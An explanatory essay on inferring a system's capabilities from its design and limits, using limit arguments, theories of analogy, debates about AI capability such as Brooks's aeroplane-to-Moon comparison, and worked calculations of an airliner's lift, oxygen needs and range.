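# Judging what a system can do from its design and known limits, without knowing its inner workings

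## What does it mean to judge a system's abilities from its design?

People often judge what a thing can do from its design, without testing it or knowing all of its inner workings. For example, an engineer says an airliner cannot fly to the Moon. A biologist concludes from a skeleton that an animal could not fly. A critic of artificial intelligence says a language model, a program trained to continue text, cannot plan.

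An engineer judging an airliner may know nothing about its fuel pumps, a biologist judging an animal may have its bones but no living muscle, and a critic judging a language model has at best a partial account of what goes on inside it. Most people immediately accept the engineer's judgement and argue about the critic's, but all three judgements can have the same logical form. Identifying that form lets us say where a doubtful judgement is weak.

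### Capability, mechanism and limit

A *capability* is what a system can do under stated conditions, whether or not it has yet done it. A new airliner, for example, is capable of crossing the Atlantic before it has ever done so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) gives the example of a person who is able to raise her arm even while it hangs still. It also compares two trained tennis players, one at the service line with a racquet and ball, the other miles from any court. Both have the general ability to serve, but only the player at the line has the specific ability, because she could serve now. Judgements from design nearly always concern general ability. For example, the claim that an airliner cannot reach the Moon means that it lacks the general ability to do so, however much fuel it has on board.

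Many philosophers reserve the word "ability" for agents and say that glasses and salt have "dispositions", but the distinction matters little here. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, the philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024) leave open whether a model is an agent, and observe that people already say "can" and "is able to" of artifacts. They start from what they take to be the working definition among people who build and test models: a model can do a task if there is some set of background conditions in which it does the task reliably. For a human expert who sorts Ming vases from forgeries, the conditions include the light in the room and the time allowed for each vase. For a language model, they include the wording of the request and the procedure for picking each next word.

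Judging a system's abilities also requires deciding what belongs to the system and what belongs to its conditions. Harding and Sharadin count only a model's core mathematical function as the model, and admit that the choice is largely a convention. They treat whatever stays fixed through every test as part of the system. An airliner with a rocket bolted underneath is plainly a new vehicle, but the boundary is less clear for a language model, which usually runs inside a *harness*, the software that supplies its tools, memory and repeated attempts. What is true of the model alone may not hold when it runs in its harness.

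A *mechanism* is the parts and operations inside a system that produce what it does. Machamer, Darden and Craver, in *Thinking About Mechanisms*, analysed it as entities and activities organised so that they bring about regular changes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015), many philosophers have since adopted a looser definition that drops the requirement of regularity but keeps organisation. Organisation distinguishes a mechanism from a mere collection of parts. An airliner's weight is the sum of its parts' weights however they are arranged, but it can fly only if they are put together in the right way.

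A *limit* is a value that some quantity cannot pass in any system of a given kind. The quantity may be height, speed, power or the number of steps in a calculation. Some limits depend mainly on totals, such as weight and stored energy, which a person can know without knowing how the system works.

### Three senses of "cannot"

"It cannot do that" may mean any of the following:

- **Cannot in principle.** No system of this kind could do it, however well anyone built it, because a law of nature or a mathematical proof rules it out.
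- **Cannot as built.** This system, with the parts it has, fails under all conditions. A rebuilt one might succeed.
- **Does not yet.** The system has failed, or nobody has seen it succeed, under the conditions that people have tried.

The claim "does not yet" covers only the conditions tried so far. "Cannot as built" covers every condition, but only for the system as it is, while "cannot in principle" covers every condition and every system of that kind. A stronger claim therefore implies the weaker ones, but not the reverse. What is impossible in principle always depends on the kind of system. Winged craft with air-breathing engines cannot reach the Moon, for example, but other vehicles can.

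*The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) makes a related distinction between latent and absent capabilities in AI models. A capability is latent if a better prompt, or an adjustment to the model's internal values while it runs, brings it out, and absent if the model would need further training. Latent capabilities belong under "does not yet" and absent ones under "cannot as built". The two can look identical from outside until somebody finds the right prompt.

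Specialists also mix up these senses. In January 2025 Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), wrote in it that early results from OpenAI's model o3 showed a breakthrough on a test of abstract reasoning, one that many experts, including him, had until recently thought out of reach. Earlier models had scored far lower. Their scores supported "does not yet", and for those particular models perhaps "cannot as built", but were weak evidence about models not yet built.

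### The limit argument

A *limit argument* is an argument for one of the two stronger claims. It has three premises and a conclusion. Let S be the system, K a class of systems, T the task, and q a quantity that the task requires.

1. **Membership premise:** S belongs to K.
2. **Bound premise:** nothing in K can exceed the value b of q.
3. **Requirement premise:** T needs more than b of q.

Conclusion: S cannot do T.

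The argument is deductively valid, so if its premises are true, its conclusion must be true. Suppose S could do T. By the requirement premise, S would then reach a value of q above b. But S belongs to K, and no member of K reaches a value above b. The three premises together therefore rule out S doing T, and anyone who rejects that conclusion must reject at least one of them.

For the airliner, K is the class of winged aircraft whose engines burn fuel with oxygen from the surrounding air, and q is height. Wings and engines fail where the air gets too thin, so no such aircraft climbs beyond some tens of kilometres, while the Moon is about 384,000 kilometres away. The gap is so wide that no detail of the fuel pumps could change the conclusion. For the extinct animal, q might be the power its muscles could deliver, which a biologist has to estimate from bones, and the gap may be much narrower.

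Language models are a harder case. The usual ones produce text one piece at a time, which restricts what comes out at each step but leaves open how much the program works out before the piece appears. A chess player also makes one move at a time, but can plan several moves ahead. A critic who argues that language models cannot plan because they work one piece at a time is therefore relying on a doubtful premise, that such a program cannot take account of what comes much later, as planning requires.

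The requirement premise depends on the meaning of "plan". The *International AI Safety Report* used the word in an everyday sense, of AI agents that plan and act towards goals with little or no human oversight. A critic who means something richer has to define it, because the argument is invalid if "plan" means one thing in the premise and another in the conclusion. The conditions have to match as well. A limit on systems that answer at once does not apply to systems that work through intermediate steps first. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers have made significant gains by letting systems use more computing power on such steps before the final answer.

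Validity also helps when the premises are only probable. If someone gives each of three premises a 95% chance of being true, the chance that at least one is false is at most 5% + 5% + 5% = 15%, so the conclusion has at least an 85% chance of being true. If each premise has a 70% chance, the same calculation gives a lower bound of only 10%.

### Arguments that resemble it

Three other arguments often reach the same conclusion, that a system cannot do something. None of them is valid, because all their premises can be true and the conclusion false.

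*Induction from similar systems* starts from a record. For example, one might infer that an airliner will not fly above a certain height because no airliner ever has. The record may be excellent evidence, but it describes what airliners *have* done rather than what they *can* do, which is the subject of a bound premise. Records and bounds are easy to confuse because people often state a record as if it were a bound. It therefore helps to ask whether a theory supports a bound premise or only a run of cases.

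An argument by *analogy* compares the case in question, the target, with a familiar case, the source. The two are alike in some respects and the source cannot do the task, so the target probably cannot either. The argument does not require a quantity or a ceiling, but it depends on whether the similarities are relevant to the task.

*Inference from failed tests* requires no knowledge of the system's design. Someone asks the system to do the task, and it fails. Harding and Sharadin's vase expert might fail because he is distracted or the light is poor, even though he still has the skill. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) points out that a language model's failure on one test item may come from ambiguous wording or a fault in the software that reads the answer.

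These arguments can support a limit argument. For instance, a long series of failures may be a good reason to suspect that a bound exists and to look for it.

### Why "can" and "cannot" need different evidence

By the definition above, a system *can* do a task if there is at least one set of conditions in which it reliably succeeds, and *cannot* if there is no such set. Harding and Sharadin build both parts of this definition into their procedure for testing models. One good demonstration is therefore enough to show that a system can do a task, but no list of failures is enough to show that it cannot, because there are always conditions that nobody has tried. Only a general statement, such as a bound premise, can cover all of them.

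It is easier to show from a system's design that it cannot do a task than that it can, because nearly every task has several requirements. To cross the Atlantic, an airliner needs enough lift, enough fuel, engines that keep running for hours, wings that don't break, and a way to navigate. If one of these is missing, the airliner can't make the crossing, and there is no need to examine the rest of the design. Showing from the drawings that it can cross means checking every requirement and knowing that the list is complete. That amounts to a full account of how the mechanism would do the job, so most people sensibly prefer a test flight.

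For the same reason, refuting a limit argument doesn't show that the system has the ability. If the biologist's estimate of muscle power turns out to be too low, muscle power may no longer rule out flight, but the animal's wings may still have been unsuited to it.

A successful demonstration doesn't always show ability, since a system can succeed by accident. Harding and Sharadin imagine a program that picks every word at random. It will eventually produce the right answer to any question, but nobody would credit it with the ability to answer them. Success can also come from memory. An expert who has already seen all the test vases with their labels shows only that he recognises those vases. Harding and Sharadin also cite work on BERT, an early language model that did well on tests of whether one statement follows from another. Much of its success came from crude rules, such as accepting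 a conclusion that shared enough words with the premises. When researchers wrote examples on which these rules gave wrong answers, its performance dropped.

Harding and Sharadin therefore add a condition to the definition. Successes count only if the best explanation of the output is that it was directed at the task. They call this "trying", without assuming that the model has an inner will, and propose a behavioural test for it. If a model answers 23 + 34 by adding, changing 23 to 24 should change its answer, but replacing the sign with the word "plus" should not. A model told to answer 57 to everything gets the original sum right but fails when the numbers change. How many successes are enough depends on the stakes, and a single one may be cause for concern if the output is harmful, such as hate speech.

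### Three levels of description

"Knowing the design" can mean several things. The vision scientist David Marr argued in *Vision* (1982) that a full understanding of any information-processing device has to cover three levels: what it computes and why, the procedure it uses, and the physical parts that carry out the procedure. An earlier working paper by Marr, *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology*, listed four levels, with a separate one between the procedure and the hardware.

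A chess program can be described at three levels. At the top level, it takes a position on the board and returns a legal move, with the aim of winning. The bottom level is the processor and memory it runs on. The middle level, called the *algorithmic level*, is the procedure that turns the position into a move. One program may look up positions in a stored table. Another may try out possible moves to a certain depth and score the results, with a set number of points for each knight and rook. These programs differ at the algorithmic level, though both play chess and may run on the same machine.

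The levels constrain one another only loosely. In Marr's example, a child who adds two numbers from right to left and carries the tens may be using the same procedure as a cash register, though the physical parts are very different. Marr also mentions a computer made of Tinkertoys, a wooden building set, that ran a standard unbeatable procedure for tic-tac-toe.

A limit argument can take its bound from any level, and the bound is only as good as the knowledge of that level. Suppose a chess program looks exactly three moves ahead. Its search will miss a trap that takes four moves to close. An opponent who knows the search depth can exploit this, but the depth can't be worked out from just the rules of chess and the make of the processor. The program might still avoid the trap without seeing it, because its scoring rule happens to give low scores to the moves that lead there, so the requirement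 premise, that avoiding the trap requires seeing it, needs care.

Marr gives an example of a bound drawn from the wrong level. People used to argue that a computer could not do what a brain does, because a brain does many things in parallel and a computer works serially, one step at a time. Marr replied that this is a difference between algorithms, and that a programmer can always rewrite a parallel procedure as a serial one. The serial version computes the same thing, so the difference doesn't limit what a computer can compute, though it may limit how fast. Speed matters for a task like catching a ball, where a correct answer that arrives a minute late is a failure.

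## When does an analogy support a conclusion?

An argument from analogy, which goes from a familiar source to a less familiar target, has two premises in its standard form:

1. The source and the target are alike in certain known respects.
2. The source has a further feature.

Conclusion: the target has that feature too, or one like it.

In *An Analogy For The State Of AI* (2020), the roboticist Brooks compared the AI of his day to early aeroplanes. Deep learning, the training of large artificial neural networks, had done for AI what light, powerful engines did for flight, he wrote. Both technologies were crude at first but would improve and change the world. He compared achieving human-level intelligence to reaching the Moon. A century of better aeroplanes would not take anyone there, because the trip needs rockets, which work on different principles. He concluded that a century of improvements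 to the basic architecture of current AI would likewise not produce human-level intelligence.

No argument by analogy is deductively valid, but some analogies are plainly better than others. The philosopher Paul Bartha reports in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* that nobody has found an acceptable rule for valid inference by analogy. Philosophers have still proposed tests, and Brooks's argument is a useful case for trying them.

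### Why counting similarities fails

Counting similarities is the simplest way to test an analogy, but the result depends on how the properties are divided and who lists them. In the nineteenth century, John Stuart Mill held that if two things agree in nine out of ten known properties, there is a probability of 0.9 that they agree in any other. But properties do not come in fixed units. A bird and an aeroplane both have wings, which could be one similarity, or two if the left and right wings are counted separately. The list isn't a random sample either, since an advocate of the conclusion looks for similarities and a critic looks for differences. Brooks admits that he started with his beliefs about AI and then found an analogy to fit them. He may still be right, but the number of similarities he found is poor evidence.

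Counting similarities also ignores relevance. In *A Logical Approach to Reasoning by Analogy* (1987), the AI researchers Davies and Russell imagined a person who has examined a single red robin, which has legs longer than its beak and a scratch on its beak. The person can reasonably expect the next red robin to have legs longer than its beak, but not to have a scratch. The two birds are equally similar in both inferences, so the degree of similarity can't explain why only one inference is good.

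An extra similarity can even mislead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of microbes in frozen Antarctic lakes, which suggest that simple life might exist on Mars. Mars is very cold today, so it resembles Antarctica more closely than it did 3.5 billion years ago, when it was probably warmer. But cold makes life harder, so microbes were more likely to live there then.

### Hesse's table

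Relevance often depends on causes. In 1966 the philosopher of science Mary Hesse set out analogies as tables with two columns, one for the source and one for the target. *Horizontal relations* link a feature of the source to the corresponding feature of the target. *Vertical relations* link features within a single case, usually as cause and effect.

Three further terms go back to the economist John Maynard Keynes. The *positive analogy* consists of the known similarities, and the *negative analogy* consists of the known differences. The *neutral analogy* consists of features of the source that are not yet known to be present or absent in the target. The feature that the conclusion attributes to the target always starts out in the neutral analogy, because if we already knew whether the target had it, there would be nothing to infer.

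In Hesse's layout, the comparison between aeroplanes and AI looks like this:

| Early aeroplanes | AI in 2020 | Part of the analogy |
|---|---|---|
| Better engines made powered flight possible | Deep learning made many new uses possible | Positive |
| Most flights needed a human pilot | Most applications needed human supervision | Positive |
| Engineers later replaced the original technology | Brooks expects the same for deep learning | Neutral |
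| Wings and engines need air | ? | Neutral |
| The air runs out long before the Moon | ? | Neutral |
| We know how far away the Moon is | Nobody knows how hard human-level intelligence is | Negative |
| Cannot reach the Moon | Cannot reach human-level intelligence? | Neutral (the conclusion) |

Hesse required a causal link, within the source, between the known similarities and the feature in the conclusion. An aeroplane can't reach the Moon because its wings and engines need air, which runs out on the way. The aeroplane column includes these causes, but they are in the rows with question marks. The known similarities, such as needing a pilot, play no part in the failure.

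Hesse held that an analogy fails if the target lacks something essential to the source. Norton, in *The Material Theory of Induction*, quotes her example of inferring that there are people on the Moon from the fact that there are people on the Earth. The argument is weak or invalid if the Moon differs from the Earth in ways that tend to prevent people from being there. The Moon's lack of air is one such difference, and it outweighs any number of similarities.

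### Bartha's two tests

Bartha built on Hesse's table but found her conditions too strict. A demand for causes would rule out every analogy in mathematics, for example. Bartha (2009), in *By Parallel Reasoning*, therefore proposed two broader tests:

- **Prior association.** In the source, there must be a clear connection between the known similarities and the feature in the conclusion. The connection may be a cause, a proof or a strong correlation.
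- **Potential for generalisation.** There must be no compelling reason to deny that the same kind of connection could hold in the target.

One of his examples concerns rectangles and boxes. Of all rectangles with a given perimeter, the square has the largest area. In the proof, the sides are x and y. Their sum is a constant c because the perimeter is fixed, so the area is x(c − x). By calculus, this is largest when x = c/2, so y = c/2 as well. By analogy, one might guess that of all boxes whose edges have a given total length, the cube has the largest volume. The proof for rectangles relies on formulas for perimeter and area and on a method for finding the maximum of a function. All of these have counterparts for boxes, so the guess is a good one. Boxes differ from rectangles in many other ways, but the proof doesn't depend on those differences.

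*Norton's material theory of analogy* (Bartha, 2020) puts the second test in a form that is easier to apply. It starts with a list of the critical factors, the features of the source that the connection depends on. At least one of them must have a known counterpart in the target, and the target must not clearly lack any of them. An analogy that passes gives a reason to take its conclusion seriously and investigate it, but does not show that the conclusion is probable.

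Whether an analogy supports a conclusion can change as people learn more. Eighteenth-century scientists compared heat to a fluid because it flows from hot places to cold ones, much as water flows downhill. The total amount of a fluid stays the same as it flows, and for a long time nobody knew that heat was different. By the middle of the nineteenth century, Joule and others had shown that heat can turn into work, so the analogy lost a similarity it depended on.

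Brooks's argument easily passes the test of prior association, because the connection between needing air and failing to reach the Moon is clear. The critical factors are that the craft needs air, that the air gives out on the way, and that the craft carries no substitute. A defender could point out that current AI also needs training data and computing power from outside, which matches the first factor. We don't know whether that supply will run out before AI reaches human-level intelligence, so AI doesn't clearly lack the other factors. On this generous reading, the argument passes both tests and its conclusion deserves investigation. But Brooks claimed much more than that when he wrote, in the terms of his comparison, that "we surely know that we are not going to fly there on winged aircraft".

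### Norton's objection and Bartha's reply

The philosopher of science John Norton thinks that the search for general tests is a mistake. Philosophers keep adding conditions to deal with counterexamples, and part of the judgement always rests on intuition. In his view, a particular fact that covers both cases justifies an analogy. He calls this the *fact of analogy*, and judging how good the analogy is requires investigating that fact.

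His simplest example is Galileo's discovery of mountains on the Moon. In 1610 Galileo reported bright points on the dark part of the Moon, just ahead of the advancing sunlight. They grew and then joined the lit area, as mountain peaks on Earth catch the sun before the plains do. The fact of analogy is that straight rays of sunlight produce the shadows on both bodies. The height of a peak then follows from geometry. A ray that grazes the Moon's surface at the edge of the lit area and continues to a peak is perpendicular to the Moon's radius at that edge. If the radius is r and the ray travels a distance d from the edge to the peak, the peak's height is √(r² + d²) − r, by Pythagoras's theorem. Galileo calculated a height of about four miles for the highest mountain, which compares well with modern estimates.

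Norton observes that the Earth plays only a small part in this reasoning. Galileo could equally have used the example of a person turning towards a lantern in a dark room, whose nose lights up before the rest of the face. The Moon belongs to the class of uneven bodies lit from one side, and the conclusion follows from what is true of that whole class. An analogy can become a limit argument in the same way. Once the class is identified and a limit is established for everything in it, the source of the analogy is no longer necessary.

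Bartha accepts this account of Galileo but replies that the fact of analogy is often the conclusion of the reasoning. A mathematician can see that the guess about boxes is worth trying without first knowing a theorem that covers both rectangles and boxes. In another of his examples, nineteenth-century physicists knew that hydrogen gives off light only at certain frequencies. Some suggested that atoms might vibrate like tuning forks, so they looked for whole-number ratios between the frequencies. They had no independent evidence that atoms behave like tuning forks, since that was the idea they were testing. The idea was wrong, but Bartha thinks it was reasonable to try it, whereas on Norton's account they had no justification.

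The two views are closer than they look, because they apply best to conclusions of different strength. Bartha himself says that nearly every analogy whose conclusion proves true turns out to have a unifying fact behind it. Before anyone knows that fact, his tests can pick out ideas worth pursuing. But showing that a system *cannot* do something requires a fact of the kind Norton describes.

An analogy between AI and aeroplanes might be supported by the principle that no machine can reach a goal if something it depends on runs out along the way. This is true of both, but also of every other machine, and it leaves open whether anything AI depends on runs out.

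### How an analogy can become deductive

Davies and Russell showed what would make an analogy deductively valid. Suppose that Bob and John each own a 1982 Ford Mustang with the same design and engine, both in good condition, and that Bob's is worth $3,500. If make, model, design, engine, condition and year together fix a car's value, then John's must be worth $3,500 too. Davies and Russell call this kind of premise a *determination rule*. If F stands for the factors and G for the outcome, the rule is:

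For all x and y, if F(x) = F(y), then G(x) = G(y).

Under this rule, any two things that agree on the factors also agree on the outcome. The rule doesn't include the price of any car, so we still need the price of Bob's car to infer the price of John's. If we already knew that every car of this kind was worth $3,500, we could price John's without the analogy. The rule also explains why some analogies fail. Make, model and year don't determine a car's colour, so John's car being red is no reason to think that Bob's is.

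Davies and Russell describe how a program could use such rules. Suppose it has to work out the native language of Jack, a British man who is six feet tall. It has information about Giuseppe, an Italian man of the same height, and Jill, a British woman two inches shorter. A program that relied on similarity in sex and height would match Jack with Giuseppe and conclude that Jack speaks Italian. With the rule that nationality determines native language (except for the Swiss), the program ignores sex and height, matches Jack with Jill and answers "English". *Determination, uniformity, and relevance* (Davies, 1988) defines uniformity, a statistical counterpart of determination for factors that only make an outcome likely.

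The main difficulty is finding a true determination rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that establishing such a rule is at least as hard as justifying the original analogy. Medical researchers, for example, test drugs on animals without knowing every factor that matters, partly to catch effects that their theories did not predict.

In aviation, some shared factors determine what a craft can do. No craft that depends on air for lift and thrust can reach the Moon, so on this point one can safely reason from an aeroplane to a helicopter. To reason from an aeroplane to AI, we would need shared factors that determine whether a technology reaches its goal. Factors like wing area do not apply to a neural network. Broader ones, such as being new, crude and quick to improve, apply to both but do not determine the outcome, since the rockets of the 1930s were also new and crude,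 and their successors reached the Moon.

### What in AI corresponds to the absence of air?

Brooks's argument would be much stronger if someone could fill in the question marks in the table. No improvement to a winged aircraft puts air where there is none. A counterpart in AI would have to work in the same way. There are at least three candidates:

- **Training data.** Language models learn largely from text that people have written, and there is only so much of it. A system that could improve only by reading more of this text would eventually run out, rather as a wing loses lift in thin air. To turn this into a limit, one would have to show that such systems can't learn enough from anything else, such as their own attempts at problems whose answers a computer can check. One would also have to show that human-level intelligence needs more than the text can teach.
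- **A missing operation.** There may be some step of reasoning that no network of the current design can carry out, whatever its size. This would be the closest match to the absence of air. It would take a theory of what these networks can compute, and a reason to think that human-level intelligence requires the missing step.
- **Rising cost.** Each further improvement may cost more than the last. This is more like climbing against gravity than like running out of air, because it is possible to pay a high price, if somebody has the resources.

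Brooks draws an analogy between AI and rocketry, based on gravity. For a planet of fixed density, gravity at the surface is proportional to diameter, and if the Earth were twice as wide, today's chemical rockets probably could not put people into orbit. He says that nobody knows how strong the corresponding pull is in AI, because nobody knows how to build human-level intelligence. He adds that two hundred years ago, no one could have argued convincingly for or against chemical rockets reaching the Moon, because the necessary facts about chemical reactions and gravity were unknown.

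This modesty about rockets is hard to reconcile with his certainty about wings. A limit argument needs a premise about what the goal requires, and if nobody knows what human-level intelligence requires, that premise is missing. He also gives no bound on current AI. He could correctly reply that we can rule out one method without knowing which other method will work. For example, a person who knew that the air thins out with height could rule out a balloon trip to the Moon without having heard of rockets. But that person would know something specific about balloons, and the essay contains nothing as specific about neural networks.

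His choice of the Moon also determines his conclusion in advance. Suppose he had compared reaching human-level intelligence to crossing the Atlantic instead. No aeroplane of 1910 could cross that ocean without stopping, but an improved one did so in 1919. The analogy would then support the conclusion that current AI needs only better engineering.

In a comment below the essay, a reader raises the related objection that the space between the Earth and the Moon is empty, whereas there are many useful systems to build between current AI and human-level intelligence. The reader suggests organic chemistry as a better analogy. People once thought only a vital force could produce the molecules of living things, and chemists then learned to make increasingly complex ones. This analogy is about as easy to construct as the one with the Moon, and it suggests gradual progress.

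### Planes and bird jobs

Guzey's satire *Planes are still decades away from displacing most bird jobs*, which also appeared on the discussion forum LessWrong, uses aircraft to argue in the opposite direction. Aeroplanes stand for AI and birds for people. The narrator, who has been on a plane and found it noisy and cramped, points out that a hummingbird can hold steady in a violent wind, that birds use far less energy to lift a given weight, and that planes flap their wings more slowly. He concludes that pigeons' jobs carrying messages and cargo are safe for the foreseeable future. The essay opens with a warning that the language model GPT-3 wrote parts of it and that it may contain false claims. One is that birds flap up to three times a second, but hummingbirds beat their wings dozens of times a second.

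The narrator counts differences, which is no better than counting similarities. Flapping is not necessary for carrying cargo, because a fixed wing with an engine also produces lift. Similarly, a list of human abilities that an AI system lacks does not show that the system can't do human work. Some differences do matter, such as an aeroplane's inability to hover in front of a flower to drink from it, but the satire gives no way to tell which of AI's shortcomings matter in the same way.

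The two essays' claims about aircraft are compatible, since aeroplanes took over much of the long-distance mail and still can't reach the Moon. Brooks himself expected AI to transform the economy and everyday life. The essays disagree about whether to compare human intelligence to a place beyond the atmosphere or to a set of jobs within it, and facts about aircraft can't settle that.

### Hypotheses and counterexamples

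An analogy can suggest what to test even if it proves nothing. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shares with the "electrical fluid" of laboratory experiments, including its colour, its crooked path and its ability to melt metals. He knew that metal points attract the fluid, thought they probably attract lightning too, and called for an experiment. In 1934 the pharmacologist Schaumann noticed that a new compound, meperidine, made the tails of mice curve into an S, an effect he had seen only with morphine. He guessed that it might also relieve pain as morphine does, and tests on animals and then on people showed that it did.

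Tests can also show that an analogy holds for one feature and fails for another. In the 1930s physicists began to model the atomic nucleus as a drop of liquid, held together by surface tension and pushed apart by the electric charge of its protons. The model implies that a nucleus with Z protons and A particles in all becomes unstable when Z²/A exceeds about 42. For the common form of uranium the value is 92²/238, or about 36, which is close enough to the limit to explain why uranium splits easily. But Norton reports that the same model predicted the energy levels of nuclei poorly. Physicists learned this by comparing the model's predictions with measurements, rather than by weighing the similarities between nuclei and drops against the differences.

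The comparison with the Moon can also be useful in this way. It suggests looking for something that current AI depends on and that runs out before AI reaches human-level intelligence. Anyone who found such a thing could state the limit directly, without the aeroplane analogy.

An analogy can also supply a counterexample to a general claim. In *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI*, Kokotajlo considers the argument that transformative AI (AI that would change the world as much as the industrial revolution did) must be far off because the human brain is so complex, efficient and poorly understood. He imagines a sceptic making the same argument about flight before the first aeroplanes. The sceptic points out that nobody can explain how birds soar without flapping or steer without crashing, and that evolution took billions of generations to produce them. People built working aeroplanes anyway. This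 one case refutes the claim that people can never match a natural ability until they understand how nature achieves it.

Kokotajlo goes further, and holds that the brain's complexity is almost no evidence that transformative AI will be difficult. Evolution, he says, typically produces complex designs even when simple ones would work almost as well. The reasoning is easy to state in terms of probability. Let C be the fact that the brain is complex. By Bayes's theorem,

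P(hard | C) / P(easy | C) = [P(C | hard) / P(C | easy)] × [P(hard) / P(easy)].

If evolution would have made the brain complex in either case, the ratio in the first bracket is close to 1, and learning C hardly changes the odds. Flight is one case that fits this pattern. Showing that the ratio is usually close to 1 would require looking at many natural abilities, including those that engineers have tried and failed to match. Even if the ratio is exactly 1, learning C only leaves the odds unchanged, so someone with other reasons to expect transformative AI to be difficult would still have those reasons.

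## How can an aircraft's limits be known without knowing its parts?

Brooks took it for granted that no winged aircraft can fly to the Moon. The reasons are simple and require almost no knowledge of what is inside the aircraft. The Boeing 777-200, a long-haul airliner with two engines and about 330 seats, is a good example because its main specifications are public. From these, one can work out whether its wings could hold it up at the edge of space, whether its engines could run there, and how far it can fly on one load of fuel. The answer about range is much less certain than the other two.

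### Wings in thin air

The *lift equation* gives the force with which a wing holds an aircraft up:

L = ½ρv²SC_L

- L is the lift, in newtons. In steady level flight it equals the aircraft's weight.
- ρ (rho) is the density of the air, in kilograms per cubic metre.
- v is the aircraft's speed through the air, in metres per second.
- S is the area of the wings, in square metres.
- C_L is the lift coefficient, a number without units.

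The lift coefficient covers the wing's shape, its angle to the airflow and everything else about the wing except its size. According to NASA, it "contains all the complex dependencies and is usually determined experimentally". Another NASA page explains that engineers put a wing in a wind tunnel, set the speed and density of the air, measure the lift and divide it by ½ρv²S. They don't have to calculate how the air moves around the wing, because this single measured number already includes the effects of that movement.

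We can check the equation against ordinary flight. *An estimation method for the fuel burn and other performance characteristics* (Poll and Schumann, 2025) lists a wing area of about 428 m² for the 777-200. Suppose the aircraft weighs 220 tonnes partway through a flight, a force of about 2.16 million newtons, and cruises at 240 m/s at a height of 12 km. The air density at that height is about 0.31 kg/m³ in the US Standard Atmosphere of 1976, a reference model of average air. The wings then need a lift coefficient of about 0.57, which is normal, since Poll and Schumann put the most efficient coefficient for this aircraft at about 0.5. They estimate that a typical airliner's wing stalls at a coefficient of about 1.4 at low speed, meaning that the air no longer flows smoothly over it and lift drops.

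At 100 km the density is only about 5.6 × 10⁻⁷ kg/m³. If the weight, wing area and lift coefficient stay the same, ρv² has to stay the same too, so the speed must rise by the square root of the ratio of the densities:

v = 240 × √(0.31 / (5.6 × 10⁻⁷)) ≈ 240 × 750 ≈ 180,000 m/s

That is 180 km/s, but no aircraft would have to fly so fast, because at about 7.8 km/s a craft at this height is in orbit. It falls towards the Earth, but the surface curves away beneath it at the same rate, so it needs no lift. Lift grows with the square of speed, so at 7.8 km/s the airliner's wings would support only (7.8/180)² of its weight, or about 0.2%.

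The aerodynamicist Theodore von Kármán proposed a similar comparison to decide where space begins. In *The Edge of Space*, McDowell (2018) reworked it for satellites, using drag instead of lift. He calculated the height at which the drag on a satellite at orbital speed equals its weight. Because the air thins so quickly with height, a tenfold difference in the satellite's drag coefficient times its area divided by its mass moves the answer only from 72 km to 87 km.

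An aircraft can also coast above the height at which its wings support it, as a ball keeps rising after it leaves the hand. The lift equation doesn't rule this out, but the aircraft's speed sets a limit on how much height it can gain. An airliner that converted all of its speed, 240 m/s, into height would gain at most v²/2g, or about 2.9 km, where v is the speed and g is the acceleration due to gravity.

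The records fit these calculations. McDowell reports that a modified Soviet MiG-25 fighter made the highest flight by an aeroplane without rockets, a brief arc to 37.65 km in 1977. The remotely piloted Helios made the highest steady flight, at 29 km in 2001. Even research balloons, which also depend on the air to stay up, have reached only 53 km. The lift equation explains why better engineering won't get aeroplanes to 100 km, let alone to the Moon.

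### Engines without oxygen

A jet engine burns fuel with oxygen from the air. At a given speed, the amount of air entering the engine is proportional to the air's density, so at 100 km the engine would get less than 1/500,000 of what it gets at 12 km. This limit is separate from the one on lift, so even if an aircraft had a wing that worked at 100 km, its engines would go out long before it got there.

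Could the airliner take its own oxygen along? Kerosene consists of roughly two hydrogen atoms for each carbon atom, and burns approximately as follows:

CH₂ + 1½ O₂ → CO₂ + H₂O

Burning 14 grams of fuel takes 48 grams of oxygen, so each kilogram of fuel needs about 3.4 kilograms. *Solution to U1*, Waitz's worked answer for engineering students at MIT, gives the 777-200's maximum fuel load as 137,000 kg. Burning all of it would take about 470,000 kg of oxygen, but the whole aircraft may weigh no more than 275,000 kg at take-off. An airliner can fly as far as it does because it takes its oxygen, which is more than three quarters of the mass it burns, from the air.

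This calculation uses the chemistry of the fuel and two weights. It doesn't depend on how the engine works, so it applies to any engine that burns kerosene.

### How far can an airliner fly?

The *Breguet range equation* estimates how far an aircraft can fly on one load of fuel. It follows from the balance of forces in steady level flight, where lift equals weight and thrust equals drag. If the aircraft gets 18 newtons of lift for each newton of drag, its engines must produce thrust equal to 1/18 of its weight. In general, the thrust is W/(L/D), where W is the weight and L/D is the ratio of lift to drag.

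To move the aircraft a short distance dx, the engines have to do work equal to the thrust times dx. Burning a small mass of fuel dm releases energy h × dm, where h is the energy in each kilogram, and the engines turn a fraction η (eta) of it into useful work. Therefore

W/(L/D) × dx = ηh × dm.

The aircraft gets lighter by g × dm as it burns the fuel. Substituting this and adding up all the short distances between take-off and landing gives

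Range = (h/g) × η × (L/D) × ln(W₁/W₂),

where W₁ is the weight at the start, W₂ is the weight at the end, and ln is the natural logarithm. The formula assumes that η and L/D stay constant throughout.

For the 777-200, Waitz takes h as 42.8 million joules per kilogram, η as 0.36 and L/D as 18. The aircraft takes off at 275,000 kg and weighs 144,000 kg empty, so the ratio of the weights is about 1.9 and its logarithm about 0.65. These values give a range of about 18,000 km. Boeing's design range was 9,600 to 13,800 km, depending on the version, so the estimate is at least 30% too high.

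The estimate is too high because it assumes that the airliner carries no passengers and lands with empty tanks. Waitz says that it comes within 10% of the published values once it includes passengers, cargo, food and reserve fuel. As a rough correction, if 330 passengers weigh 100 kg each with their luggage, the final weight rises to 177,000 kg and the range falls to about 12,500 km. Keeping 10,000 kg of fuel in reserve reduces the range to about 10,900 km, well inside Boeing's figures.

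The other inputs are uncertain too, though their errors can cancel. Poll and Schumann's figures for the 777-200 imply a lift-to-drag ratio of about 20.5, 14% higher than the value Waitz used, but their engine efficiency is 0.331, 8% lower than his. Range depends on the product of the two, and the products differ by less than 5%.

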